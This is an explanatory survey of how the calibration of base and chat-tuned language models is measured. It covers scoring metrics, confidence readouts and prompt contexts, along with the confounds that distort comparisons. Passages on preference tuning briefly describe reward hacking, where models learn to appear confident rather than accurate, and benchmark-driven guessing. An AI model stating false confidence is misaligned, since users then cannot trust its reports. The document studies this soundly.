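# Confounds in comparing the calibration of base and chat-tuned language models

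## The comparison and the two explanations it is meant to decide

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible next token of a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. Researchers can check these probabilities as they would a weather forecaster's, by testing whether about 70% of the answers given 70% confidence are right. Calibration is this agreement between confidence and accuracy. A model is overconfident when its confidence exceeds its accuracy.

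Many researchers have reported that a model is well calibrated after the first stage of its training and overconfident after its developer has turned it into a chat assistant. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) repeat the claim in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, writing that "instruction tuning and RLHF hurt calibration, even when accuracy improves". Instruction tuning and RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) are steps in turning a model into an assistant. Researchers disagree about the cause of the overconfidence. One explanation is that it comes from the text that every model learns from at the start, and another is that it comes from later training that rewards the answers people like. Comparing the two models is meant to decide between these explanations, but experimenters rarely measure both models in the same way, so some of the gap may come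 from the measurement.

### From base model to chat assistant

The developer first pretrains the model on a very large body of text, adjusting it to lower its cross-entropy loss, the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The result is a base model, which only continues text, so it may well follow a bare question with a second question instead of an answer.

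Post-training is everything the developer does after pretraining to turn the base model into a chat-tuned model. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model on example prompts and answers with the same next-token loss as pretraining. Preference tuning follows. In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains the language model to produce answers with a high predicted reward. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on the pairs directly, without a separate reward model, by raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Some developers add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program sets the reward by checking the answer, for example whether a mathematical result is correct.

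Some developers of open models publish a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, after every training stage. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) follows one such series, built on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, from the base model through SFT and DPO to RLVR. *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (Xia, Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) studies checkpoints from the same three post-training stages, mostly in OLMo, a model family with public training data. Most published comparisons include only the base and final models, and they attribute the combined effect of all the stages to "post-training" or "alignment".

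### Scoring confidence: a worked example

Measuring calibration requires a confidence between 0 and 1 and a verdict of right or wrong for each answer. The table below lists ten invented answers, and its last column will be used to calculate the Brier score.

| Answer | Confidence | Correct? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | yes | 0.0001 |
| 2 | 0.95 | yes | 0.0025 |
| 3 | 0.91 | no | 0.8281 |
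| 4 | 0.88 | yes | 0.0144 |
| 5 | 0.82 | yes | 0.0324 |
| 6 | 0.74 | yes | 0.0676 |
| 7 | 0.69 | no | 0.4761 |
| 8 | 0.62 | no | 0.3844 |
| 9 | 0.35 | yes | 0.4225 |
| 10 | 0.25 | no | 0.0625 |

Six of the ten are right, and the average confidence is 0.72, so this imaginary model is somewhat overconfident overall.

Expected calibration error (ECE) looks at the gap more finely. It sorts the $N$ answers into bins $B_m$ by confidence, takes the absolute difference between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages these differences, weighting each bin by its size:

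$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

With bins 0.2 wide, answers 1 to 5 fall in the top bin. Their average confidence is 0.91 and four of the five are right, a gap of 0.11. Answers 6 to 8 have an average confidence of 0.683 and one is right, a gap of 0.35. Answers 9 and 10 have an average confidence of 0.30 and one is right, a gap of 0.20, but here confidence is too low. The ECE is 0.5 × 0.11 + 0.3 × 0.35 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.20.

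The Brier score, which needs no bins, is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. Here the score is 0.229, the mean of the last column.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. For example, six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. If the right answer has higher confidence in 18 of them, the AUROC is 18/24, or 0.75, compared with 0.5 for chance.

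The three measures can disagree. If every confidence in the table were set to the model's overall accuracy of 0.60, ECE would fall to zero. But the confidences would no longer help distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, so AUROC would drop to 0.5, and the Brier score would rise to 0.24. If post-training instead moved every confidence halfway towards 1, so that 0.25 became 0.625 and 0.95 became 0.975, ECE would rise to 0.26 and the Brier score to 0.281. AUROC would stay at 0.75 because the order of the answers would not change, so a study that reported only AUROC would miss this overconfidence.

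### The GPT-4 charts

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) found in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that large base models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. They also looked briefly at models after RLHF, which they wrote "naively seem miscalibrated". But a simple change to the temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens a model's probabilities, made these models fairly well calibrated on several tests.

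The comparison that later papers usually cite appeared the next year, in a pair of charts in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI took a subset of MMLU, a benchmark of four-option questions in 57 subjects, and recorded the log-probability that the model gave to each of the letters A, B, C and D. It sorted these confidences into bins and plotted the accuracy within each bin. Each question contributes four entries, one for the right letter and three for the wrong ones. The reported ECE was 0.007 for the pretrained model and 0.074 for the post-trained one, so the average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from under one percentage point to about seven.

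OpenAI leaves a good deal unstated:

- which MMLU questions it used, and how many;
- how it worded the prompt, and whether either model saw solved examples first;
- whether the post-trained model received the question inside its chat template, the special tokens and role labels that mark user and assistant turns;
- the temperature at which it read the probabilities, and whether it rescaled them so that the four letters sum to one.

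OpenAI specifies solved examples in the prompt for its table of benchmark scores, five for MMLU, but does not say whether it used that prompt for the calibration charts. It also gives no calibration chart for any model between the base and RLHF models. OpenAI notes that these two models did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions. A fall in accuracy is therefore an unlikely explanation for the gap in calibration, though the exam questions were different from those used for the charts.

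Later work on open models also finds worse calibration after chat tuning, but the size of the effect varies widely. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) also scored all four MMLU options, for six pairs of models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. ECE ranged from 0.040 to 0.103 for the base models and from 0.109 to 0.421 for the chat-tuned models in their chat template. GPT-4's ECE of 0.074, which OpenAI presented as significant damage, is within the range of these base models, so ECE values from different set-ups are hard to compare.

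Huang and colleagues make the strongest recent version of the claim, calling post-training "a primary driver" of confident errors. They asked five pairs of base and tuned models 22,267 factual questions with free-form answers. ECE was between 0.017 and 0.097 for the base models and between 0.262 and 0.400 for the tuned ones. But in every pair the tuned model was also 8 to 11 percentage points less accurate, whereas Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues saw accuracy rise after tuning. The tuned models may have lost some factual recall, or the prompts and grading may have suited them less well. In either case, lower accuracy at the same confidence raises ECE.

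Developers have mostly stopped reporting calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports and model cards of nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3, and found no calibration results.

### The pretraining account

On the pretraining account, models are overconfident because they learn from overconfident text. People who state their confidence in writing tend to use high, round numbers, and a model trained to continue such text will do the same. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023) reports that models asked for a percentage answered mostly in multiples of five between 80% and 100%, much like the patterns that earlier work had found in training text. Xia and colleagues, who traced stated confidence back to training examples, also suspect that one OLMo model learns how people express certainty without learning what justifies it.

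This account is mainly about verbalized confidence, which a model writes out as a number or in words. It explains less about token confidence, the kind OpenAI charted, which is computed from the probabilities of the answer's tokens. The evidence from round numbers is also limited, because GPT-3.5 and Vicuna, two of the models in that study, had already been through post-training. The supervised examples and preferred answers used in post-training are also human-style text, so the models' resemblance to human writing does not show at which stage they acquired the habit.

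### The preference-tuning account

The rival explanation is that human raters often prefer a fluent, assured answer to a hedged one, and a reward model fitted to their choices reproduces this bias. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes the result as reward hacking, in which training makes the model appear more confident, which correlates with reward, instead of making it more accurate. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) reports that reward models favour high stated confidence regardless of the answer's quality.

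A related mechanism applies to token confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues summarise work by Xiao and colleagues (2025) on "preference collapse", in which training towards the preferred answer reduces the probability of alternatives that might have been correct. Huang and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect this from DPO. The standard loss keeps falling as the model widens the margin between the preferred and rejected answers, and no term limits that margin when the model has no factual basis for either answer.

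*BaseCal* (2026) lists other candidate mechanisms from earlier work besides these two, including overlap between the fine-tuning and pretraining data, and catastrophic forgetting (the loss of earlier learning during later training). Both could operate during supervised fine-tuning, before preference training begins.

### Why a calibrated model still guesses

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, offer an argument that bears on both accounts. It begins with pretraining. Let $p$ be the distribution of the training text and $\hat{p}$ that of the base model, and let $A$ be the set of texts to which the model gives more than some threshold probability. The quantity

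$$\delta = |\hat{p}(A) - p(A)|$$

compares how often the model generates texts in $A$ with how often they occur in the training distribution. Suppose the model generates them too often. Then multiplying their probabilities by a factor slightly below one, and renormalising, would lower the cross-entropy loss, which means that training has not yet reached a minimum. Kalai and colleagues show that δ is exactly the size of the slope of the loss with respect to that factor. A model at a minimum, and flexible enough to make such an adjustment, therefore has a δ near zero.

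This is a weak form of calibration, as they acknowledge, because it holds at a single threshold, whereas ECE covers the whole range. It also concerns the probabilities the model assigns to whole texts, not the percentages it writes down as confidence in its own answers.

Calibration also does not prevent falsehoods. A model that spreads its probability evenly over 365 possible birthdays is perfectly calibrated about them, but almost always wrong when it names one. In a simplified setting with arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues prove that a calibrated base model's error rate is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that aligned models should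 be poorly calibrated in this sense, because they should not hallucinate. A loss of calibration could therefore be progress if post-training has moved probability from guesses to "I don't know". The GPT-4 charts cannot show such a shift, because they cover only the four answer letters.

The other half of the argument explains why guessing persists through post-training. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed in 2025 gave no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, a guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, and an abstention earns nothing. Developers who use these scores to choose models, data and algorithms therefore end up favoring models that guess. The 2026 paper gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three quarters wrong, yet its accuracy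 was slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which abstained often and made far fewer errors. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a penalty in the question itself. A wrong answer would lose *t*/(1 − *t*) points (3 points for *t* = 0.75), so answering would raise the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds *t*.

This pressure acts after pretraining, but it comes from benchmarks and need not involve anyone's preference for confident answers. It predicts more guessing, which is narrower than overconfidence. Accuracy scoring gives credit for a right answer regardless of the model's confidence, so a model could answer every question and still correctly assign 20% confidence to the doubtful answers. A study that finds more guessing after post-training therefore does not show that calibration got worse.

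### What each account predicts

In their simplest forms the two accounts lead to different expectations at each stage.

| Model | Pretraining account | Preference-tuning account |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Stated confidence is already too high and bunches at round figures | Well calibrated |
| Supervised-only | About as overconfident as the base model, unless the examples teach a different style | Close to the base model, since the loss is the same |
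| Preference-tuned | Overconfident, with little added by this stage | Clearly more overconfident than the supervised-only model |

If a study compares only a base model and a finished assistant, a rise in overconfidence could come from either stage of post-training. Results from studies that also test the supervised-only model lean towards the preference-tuning explanation, though not uniformly. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports a DPO model much worse calibrated than its supervised-only and base relatives. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites Xie and colleagues (2026) for the same division between supervised training and methods that optimise a reward. However, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite Zhu and colleagues (2023), who identified instruction tuning and synthetic data as the main causes of miscalibration.

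The top row has a different problem. The pretraining account predicts that a base model will state too much confidence, while the GPT-4 charts show that the base model's token probabilities are accurate. Both can be true of the same model, so the charts, which are the best-known evidence for the standard claim, are weak evidence against the pretraining account.

Both accounts can be true. A reward can only strengthen assured phrasing that the model already sometimes produces, and pretraining text is an obvious source of that phrasing. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026), a study of the internal components behind inflated stated confidence, suggests that post-training may strengthen an existing prior towards overconfident behaviour. If so, the useful question is how much each stage contributes, which may differ between stated confidence and token confidence.

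### The choices a comparison must make

Anyone measuring those contributions has to make the following choices, each of which can create or hide a gap between the models.

1. How to read confidence: from token probabilities, from a number the model states, or from how often repeated samples agree.
2. How to prompt. Base models usually need solved examples to answer in a usable form, and chat-tuned models normally run inside a chat template.
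3. How to extract and grade answers, given that a base model may run on past its answer or ignore the requested format.
4. What temperature to use, since Kadavath and colleagues could remove much of the apparent damage from RLHF by changing it.
5. How to score two models that differ in accuracy or give different answers to the same question.
6. Which checkpoints to compare, and whether a supervised-only model is among them.

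Even a comparison that handles all six well can only identify the training stage at which overconfidence appears. To find the cause within that stage, researchers have to change the training, for instance by altering the reward, or trace the model's confidence back to particular training text.

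## Choosing how confidence is read: token probability, stated confidence or repeated sampling

Experimenters measure a model's confidence in four main ways. They compute it from the probabilities of the answer's tokens, ask the model whether a proposed answer is true, ask it to state its confidence as a percentage, or sample many answers and count how often they agree. These methods can give very different numbers for the same answer from the same model.

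### One question through four readouts

The question "Who wrote *Frankenstein*?" shows how each readout works. All the probabilities in this example are invented.

The simplest form of token confidence uses a multiple-choice question. The experimenter lists the options, (A) Mary Shelley, (B) Bram Stoker, (C) Percy Shelley and (D) Lord Byron, ends the prompt with "Answer:", and reads the probability of each letter as the next token. Suppose A gets 0.54, C 0.27, B 0.06 and D 0.03. The remaining 0.10 is spread over other tokens. Dividing by the letters' total of 0.90 raises the confidence in A from 0.54 to 0.60. This rescaling makes more difference for a chat-tuned model, because it often opens its reply with a word like "Certainly" instead of a letter.

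Kadavath and colleagues stress that reading confidence from the probabilities of the answer letters works only if the model sees the options. These probabilities measure only how the listed options compare with one another. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration became much worse.

When a question has no answer options, the experimenter scores the text of the answer by multiplying its token probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it. If each word is one token, and "Mary" has a probability of 0.60 and "Shelley" after it 0.90, the whole answer has a probability of 0.54. "Mary Wollstonecraft Shelley" is just as correct, but if "Wollstonecraft" has a probability of only 0.08 and the final "Shelley" 0.95, the product is 0.05. Long answers and unusual wordings therefore get low confidence even when they are correct.

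Many researchers correct for length by taking the geometric mean of the $n$ token probabilities:

$$c = \Bigl(\prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i\Bigr)^{1/n}$$

This gives 0.73 for "Mary Shelley" and 0.36 for the longer form, but the result is no longer the probability of any event. If "Percy Shelley" had token probabilities of 0.25 and 0.90, its score would be 0.47, and the two rival answers' scores would add up to 1.20. ECE treats such a score as the probability of being right, even though it may not be.

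P(True) avoids the problem of wording. The experimenter shows the model the question and a proposed answer, asks whether the answer is (A) True or (B) False, and reads the probability of each option. If "true" gets 0.62 and "false" gets 0.31, P(True) is 0.62 / (0.62 + 0.31), or about 0.67. The model must be able to judge an answer as well as produce one. For the base models that Kadavath and colleagues tested, P(True) was poorly calibrated and mostly close to 50% when the prompt contained no solved examples. Adding solved examples improved calibration, as did showing the model several of its other attempts at the same question.

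For verbalized confidence, the experimenter asks the model for a number and takes it at face value. This requires that the model follow the request and that the number depend on the answer, and the second condition is harder to check. Stated numbers are also coarse. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé asked Qwen3-32B to label film-review sentences as positive or negative and state its confidence. It used only eight different values on the whole dataset, and it gave exactly 95% for more than half of its answers. Weighting each possible digit by its token probability produced 630 distinct values on the same dataset but left the average ECE over four datasets almost unchanged, at 0.234 against 0.235.

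Repeated sampling measures confidence as the share of samples that give the same answer. Suppose ten samples give "Mary Shelley" five times, "Mary Wollstonecraft Shelley" once, "Shelley" once, "Percy Shelley" twice and "Bram Stoker" once. Counting identical strings gives a confidence of 0.5. Grouping by meaning gives 0.6, or 0.7 if the grader takes "Shelley" to mean Mary. At a temperature of 1, the grouped share estimates the total probability of all the wordings of an answer, whereas whole-answer scoring gives each wording its own probability. The model's answers must be short and clear enough to group. Using few samples also limits the possible confidence values; with four, the share can only be 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1.

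| Readout | Confidence in "Mary Shelley" | What the model must do | What the experimenter needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter probability | 0.54, or 0.60 rescaled | Answer with a listed letter | Token probabilities |
| Whole-answer probability | 0.54 | Give the answer at once, in the expected words | Token probabilities |
| Length-normalized probability | 0.73 | Give the answer at once | Token probabilities |
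| P(True) | 0.67 | Judge a proposed answer | Token probabilities |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.95 | Turn a judgement into a number on request | Text output |
| Sampling confidence | 0.5 to 0.7 | Give short answers that can be grouped | Text output, many times over |

Access often determines which method is used, because some commercial services do not return token probabilities. Cost matters too. Merdjanovska and colleagues estimate that asking for a stated confidence costs 1.7 times as much as asking for the label alone, and that drawing four samples costs four times as much.

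### The same base model can look calibrated or miscalibrated

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured confidence in several ways on the same six base models. They read the letter probabilities on MMLU, and they also presented each of the four options in turn and asked how likely it was to be correct. They measured this likelihood as P(True), as a percentage, and as a phrase on a seven-step scale from "very low" to "very high", which they converted to evenly spaced numbers. The table gives the ECE for each base model.

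| Base model | Letter probability | P(True) | Stated percentage | Stated phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.191 | 0.348 | 0.316 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.027 | 0.173 | 0.275 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.164 | 0.454 | 0.412 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.133 | 0.404 | 0.359 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.021 | 0.456 | 0.345 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.043 | 0.521 | 0.336 |
| Average | 0.062 | 0.096 | 0.393 | 0.340 |

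Gemma 3 27B has an ECE of 0.043 by P(True) and 0.521 by stated percentage on the same questions. Only one option in four is right, so if its stated percentages were too high throughout, they averaged about 77%. The models' ranking also changes, with Gemma 3 4B the best of the six by P(True) and the second worst by stated percentage.

Badly formatted output cannot explain the high figures. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared the probabilities the base model assigned to every completion from 0% to 100%, corrected for a bias towards short labels, and took the most likely one, so the model did not have to generate a percentage itself.

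The low ECE figures for Gemma need more caution. A program that assigned 25% to every option would have an ECE of zero on this test and a Brier score of 0.1875. The Brier scores for P(True) were 0.180 for Gemma 3 27B and 0.188 for Gemma 3 4B, so these two models may have done little more than assign 25% to every option. Llama 3.1 70B is a better example because its Brier score of 0.099 by P(True) shows that it could separate right options from wrong ones. Its ECE still rises from 0.027 to 0.173 when the readout changes from P(True) to a stated percentage.

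### Comparing one model's token confidence with another's stated confidence

These differences invalidate the common practice of measuring the base model's calibration from its token probabilities, as in OpenAI's GPT-4 charts, measuring the chat assistant's from the percentages it states, and attributing the whole gap to post-training.

Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026) used both readouts on both models in each of three pairs, and their results in *Are You Sure You're Sure?* show the size of the error. They took the option with the highest likelihood as the model's answer and its share of the options' total likelihood as the token confidence. To get the stated confidence, they then showed the model that answer and asked for the probability that it was correct. The table gives the ECE for three of their nine combinations of model and test. ARC-Easy contains school science questions, and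 CommonsenseQA tests everyday knowledge.

| Model and test | Base, token | Tuned, token | Base, stated | Tuned, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 0.005 | 0.059 | 0.166 | 0.237 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, CommonsenseQA | 0.016 | 0.127 | 0.591 | 0.470 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ARC-Easy | 0.080 | 0.085 | 0.330 | 0.085 |

For Llama on MMLU, calibration error rises by 0.232 in the mixed comparison, from 0.005 to 0.237. In the matched comparisons, it rises by 0.054 for token confidence and 0.071 for stated confidence, so most of the apparent damage comes from changing the readout. For Qwen on CommonsenseQA, the error rises from 0.016 to 0.470 in the mixed comparison, even though the tuned model's stated confidence was better calibrated than the base model's.

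Tuning made token confidence worse in all nine combinations and improved stated confidence in six. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) also reports mixed effects. By an approximate confidence measure for free-text output, five of eight tuned models were worse calibrated than their base versions and three were better.

Tuning can improve ECE and still make a model overconfident. On ARC-Easy, both versions of Llama were right 82.2% of the time, but average stated confidence was 49.2% for the base model and 90.4% for the tuned one. Tuning therefore took the model from 33 points underconfident to 8.2 points overconfident. Across the nine combinations, average stated confidence was below accuracy in eight for the base models and above accuracy in six for the tuned models.

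Proskurina and colleagues asked only about the option the model had chosen, while Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about all four. This may explain why the first result seems to contradict the high stated confidence that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues appear to have found in base models. A base model that stated 50% for everything would look underconfident in the first design, since Llama's chosen answers on MMLU were right 64% of the time, and overconfident in the second, where 25% of the options are right. We would then learn little from either result about how certain the model is.

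Some base models' stated confidence levels appear uninformative. Base Qwen2.5 7B stated its highest average confidence (59.8%) on MMLU, where it was least accurate, and its lowest (27.4%) on CommonsenseQA, where it answered 85.2% correctly. Proskurina and colleagues could read every confidence level because they constrained the output to a number, but that number may not be an assessment of the answer.

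### Where the case for stated confidence came from

Many researchers use stated confidence for chat-tuned models because of Tian, Mitchell and colleagues' *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023). They tested ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2 and Llama-2-70B-Chat on trivia, science questions and TruthfulQA, whose questions are designed to draw out common misconceptions. They concluded that stated confidence was typically better calibrated than the models' own probabilities, often with half the ECE.

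The effect was clear for the GPT models on trivia, where ECE fell from 0.140 to 0.068 for ChatGPT and from 0.078 to 0.024 for GPT-4. On the science questions, ChatGPT improved only from 0.256 to 0.234 with a single guess, but reached 0.065 when the prompt asked for four guesses with a probability for each. ChatGPT's ECE on trivia was 0.068 when it gave its answer and confidence together, but 0.131 when it gave the confidence in a second reply. Claude 1's stated confidence was slightly worse calibrated on two of the three datasets, and Tian and colleagues describe the results for Llama as mixed.

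Tian and colleagues compared stated confidence with sampling confidence, although later papers often cite their work as a comparison between stated confidence and token probabilities. Several of the models did not expose their token probabilities, so the researchers drew ten samples and used the frequency of the most common answer. The base version of Llama-2-70B appears only in a chart of log probabilities, which shows that RLHF generally made these probabilities less well calibrated. The paper is evidence about how to read confidence from certain chat assistants of 2023. It cannot show whether post-training made stated confidence better or worse, because the researchers never asked a base model to state its confidence.

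Token probability has often done better than stated confidence in more recent tests on open models. Proskurina and colleagues found that token confidence was better calibrated for the tuned models in eight of nine combinations and tied in the ninth. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) compares the Brier scores of P(True) and stated confidence. On trivia, P(True) was better for Olmo-3-7B-Instruct (0.170 against 0.272), but stated confidence was better for Qwen3-8B (0.246 against 0.325) and gpt-oss-20b (0.120 against 0.244). On grade-school mathematics, stated confidence was better for all three.

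One reason for the disagreement is that stated confidence reflects more than token probability. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026) traced the internal signals behind stated confidence in Gemma 3 27B and two other models by altering activations and blocking attention between parts of the text. The models formed a representation of confidence just after the answer and retrieved it when prompted for a number. That representation explained much of the variation in stated confidence that token log-probabilities left unexplained. A model could therefore be well calibrated by one readout and poorly calibrated by the other, even if both measurements are sound.

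### One answer scored in three contexts

The probability of an answer depends on the text before it, so researchers who use token probabilities must still choose that text. Kim and Kang (2026) measured the effect of this choice in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*. They ran five open chat-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on four question sets (TriviaQA, SciQ, TruthfulQA and four MMLU subjects), giving 20 combinations. Each model answered every question once, using Tian and colleagues' prompt, which asks for a guess and the probability that it is correct.

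Kim and Kang then held the answer, its stated confidence and its label of right or wrong fixed. They changed only the context in which they computed the length-normalized token confidence of that answer:

- In the bare context, the user's message contains the question followed by "Answer:", and the answer opens the model's reply.
- In the "Answer:" slot, the user's message contains only the question, and the reply begins with "Answer:".
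- In the "Guess:" slot, the user's message contains the full request for a guess and a probability, and the reply begins with "Guess:". The model originally produced its answer here.

In the bare context, the ECEs of stated and token confidence differed by 0.304 on average, regardless of which was lower. Moving to the "Guess:" slot shifted this difference by 0.287 on average, and the 95% interval for the shift excluded zero in 19 of the 20 combinations. In eight combinations, the better-calibrated readout changed with the context, and the interval for the difference excluded zero in both contexts.

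Mean token confidence rose from 0.149 in the bare context to 0.732 in the "Guess:" slot. It was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations in the bare context and above accuracy in all 20 in the "Guess:" slot. A researcher could describe the same models, giving the same answers, as underconfident or overconfident depending on the context. Average ECE was 0.309 in one context and 0.308 in the other, so it would not reveal the difference.

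The context also changed how token confidence ranked the answers, which rescaling the probabilities could not do. When Kim and Kang read token confidence in the "Guess:" slot instead of the bare context, its AUROC rose in all 20 combinations, from 0.568 to 0.757 on average. The AUROC of stated confidence stayed at 0.702, so stated confidence was a better guide to which answers were right than token confidence in the bare context, but a worse one than token confidence in the "Guess:" slot.

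To find out which part of the context was responsible, Kim and Kang combined four user prompts with the two markers. The table shows the averages over the 20 combinations.

| User prompt | AUROC after "Answer:" | AUROC after "Guess:" | Mean confidence after "Answer:" | Mean confidence after "Guess:" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.549 | 0.611 | 0.185 | 0.229 |
| Request for a short answer only | 0.722 | 0.719 | 0.562 | 0.582 |
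| Full request without the probability | 0.742 | 0.759 | 0.608 | 0.663 |
| Full request | 0.709 | 0.757 | 0.612 | 0.732 |

Most of the change comes from telling the model to give only a short answer. This is probably because a chat-tuned model often answers a plain question with a sentence, so a bare name at the start of the reply has a low probability whether it is right or wrong. Asking for a probability hardly affects the ranking after "Guess:", but raises mean confidence from 0.663 to 0.732. The readout with the better ECE differed between the plain question and the request for a short answer in four combinations, even though neither prompt asks for confidence.

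Part of the high confidence in the "Guess:" slot also arises because the models chose their answers there by taking the most likely token at each step, which favours a high score in that same context. Kim and Kang checked this with a second set of answers, which the models gave when asked only for a short answer. In the bare context, the two sets had nearly the same token confidence, but in the "Guess:" slot, the answers produced there had token confidence 0.187 higher than the second set.

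The shift was at least as large in four bigger chat-tuned models, up to 72 billion parameters. In the base versions of the original five models, it was about half as large, at 0.140 in ECE, and token AUROC rose in only nine of the 20 combinations. The base figures are less certain because the base models often ignored the requested format. If the difference is real, changing the scoring context moves a chat-tuned model's confidence more than a base model's, which would affect any comparison between the two, even if both were given the same words.

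Context affects letter probabilities less. When Kim and Kang showed the options and asked for a letter, the shift in ECE was at most 0.057 for four of the five models, though it reached 0.343 for Qwen3.5-9B on one dataset. Even the bare prompt in this test asked for only a letter. In free-text answers, the choice between the first token's probability and the length-normalized score had a smaller effect than context, moving the ECE difference by about 0.05 to 0.06.

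Stated confidence varies with details that don't affect whether an answer is correct. When Kim and Kang supplied answers for the models to rate, the models gave the standard form of a correct trivia answer 0.114 more confidence than another accepted form. Across all the datasets, they gave the standard form of a correct answer only 0.056 more than a plausible wrong answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that chat-tuned models state more confidence in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as a user's.

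Published comparisons often leave these conditions unclear. Kim and Kang examined 15 probability-based measures from 12 studies and found that the context was fully stated for only 11. By their reading, the prompt asked for confidence in six of the measures but not in the other nine.

### The two accounts often rest on different readouts

The pretraining account is mainly about stated confidence, whereas the GPT-4 charts concern token probabilities. The tracing work by Xia and colleagues shows how narrow the evidence for the pretraining account can be. They asked for a probability between 0 and 1 after each answer, then estimated which training examples most influenced that number. For OLMo2-13B, examples about confidence had more influence than examples about the question and answer, which came out ahead 0.78 times for every time the confidence examples did. For the smaller OLMo2-7B the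 ratio was 1.42, so examples about the question and answer had more influence. If OLMo2-13B depends on stock phrases of confidence in its training data, that would support the pretraining account for that model, but it would explain only the number that a tuned model writes, not the probabilities of its answer tokens.

Some evidence about wording, however, supports the preference-tuning account rather than the pretraining account. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) counted expressions of certainty and doubt in the answers of nine deployed models. Six models used significantly more expressions of certainty than of doubt, and 47% of the answers that expressed certainty were wrong. After examining base models, instruction-tuned models, reward models and human preference data, the researchers identified RLHF as a key cause and found that human raters were biased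 against expressions of uncertainty. But a count of phrases does not give a confidence level for each answer.

Proskurina and colleagues' matched pairs are more useful here because they provide both token probabilities and stated confidence. The token-probability results are consistent with the view that post-training harms calibration. Most of the base models stated too little confidence, which is evidence against the simplest pretraining account, under which they should already state too much. That evidence is weak if the base models' stated numbers were mostly uninformative.

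### A rule for choosing a readout

A comparison should use the same readout for both models, chosen to suit the claim being tested. To test whether post-training distorts a model's probabilities, researchers should read the probabilities of the answer letters with the options visible, because both kinds of model can usually answer in that form. For free-text answers, they should either use sampling confidence or compute token confidence in the prompt that produced the answer and publish that prompt in full. Kim and Kang recommend using that prompt when a model scores its own answers, because the score will be used with it.

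If the claim is about the confidence users see, both models should state their confidence in the same kind of answer, either the chosen one or every option. The base model's stated confidence should also be informative, with an AUROC clearly above 0.5 and a better Brier score than a constant forecast equal to the model's accuracy. If it fails these checks, the study should report that this base model has no usable stated confidence under that prompt, and should not substitute its token confidence.

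## Prompting both models: solved examples, instructions and the chat template

Researchers who use the same readout for both models usually give them different prompts. The base model gets a few-shot prompt, which shows it several solved questions so that it continues the pattern. The chat-tuned model gets an instruction inside its chat template because, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, every stage of post-training relies on that formatting. The models then differ in both training and prompt, and a gap in calibration can come from either.

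### One question in three prompts

The table shows how an experimenter might put the *Frankenstein* question to a model in each form.

| Prompt form | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Plain, few-shot | Five other questions, each with lettered options and a line such as "Answer: C". Then "Question: Who wrote *Frankenstein*?", the four options and "Answer:" |
| Plain, no examples | "The following is a multiple-choice question (with answer)." Then the question, the four options and "Answer:" |
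| Instruction in a chat template | A marker that opens the user's turn, "Answer the following multiple-choice question.", the question and the four options. Then markers that close the user's turn and open the assistant's, followed by "Answer:" |

The few-shot prompt includes solved examples that show what an answer looks like, while the plain prompt without examples only implies it. The chat prompt includes an explicit instruction to answer and places the answer in the assistant's turn.

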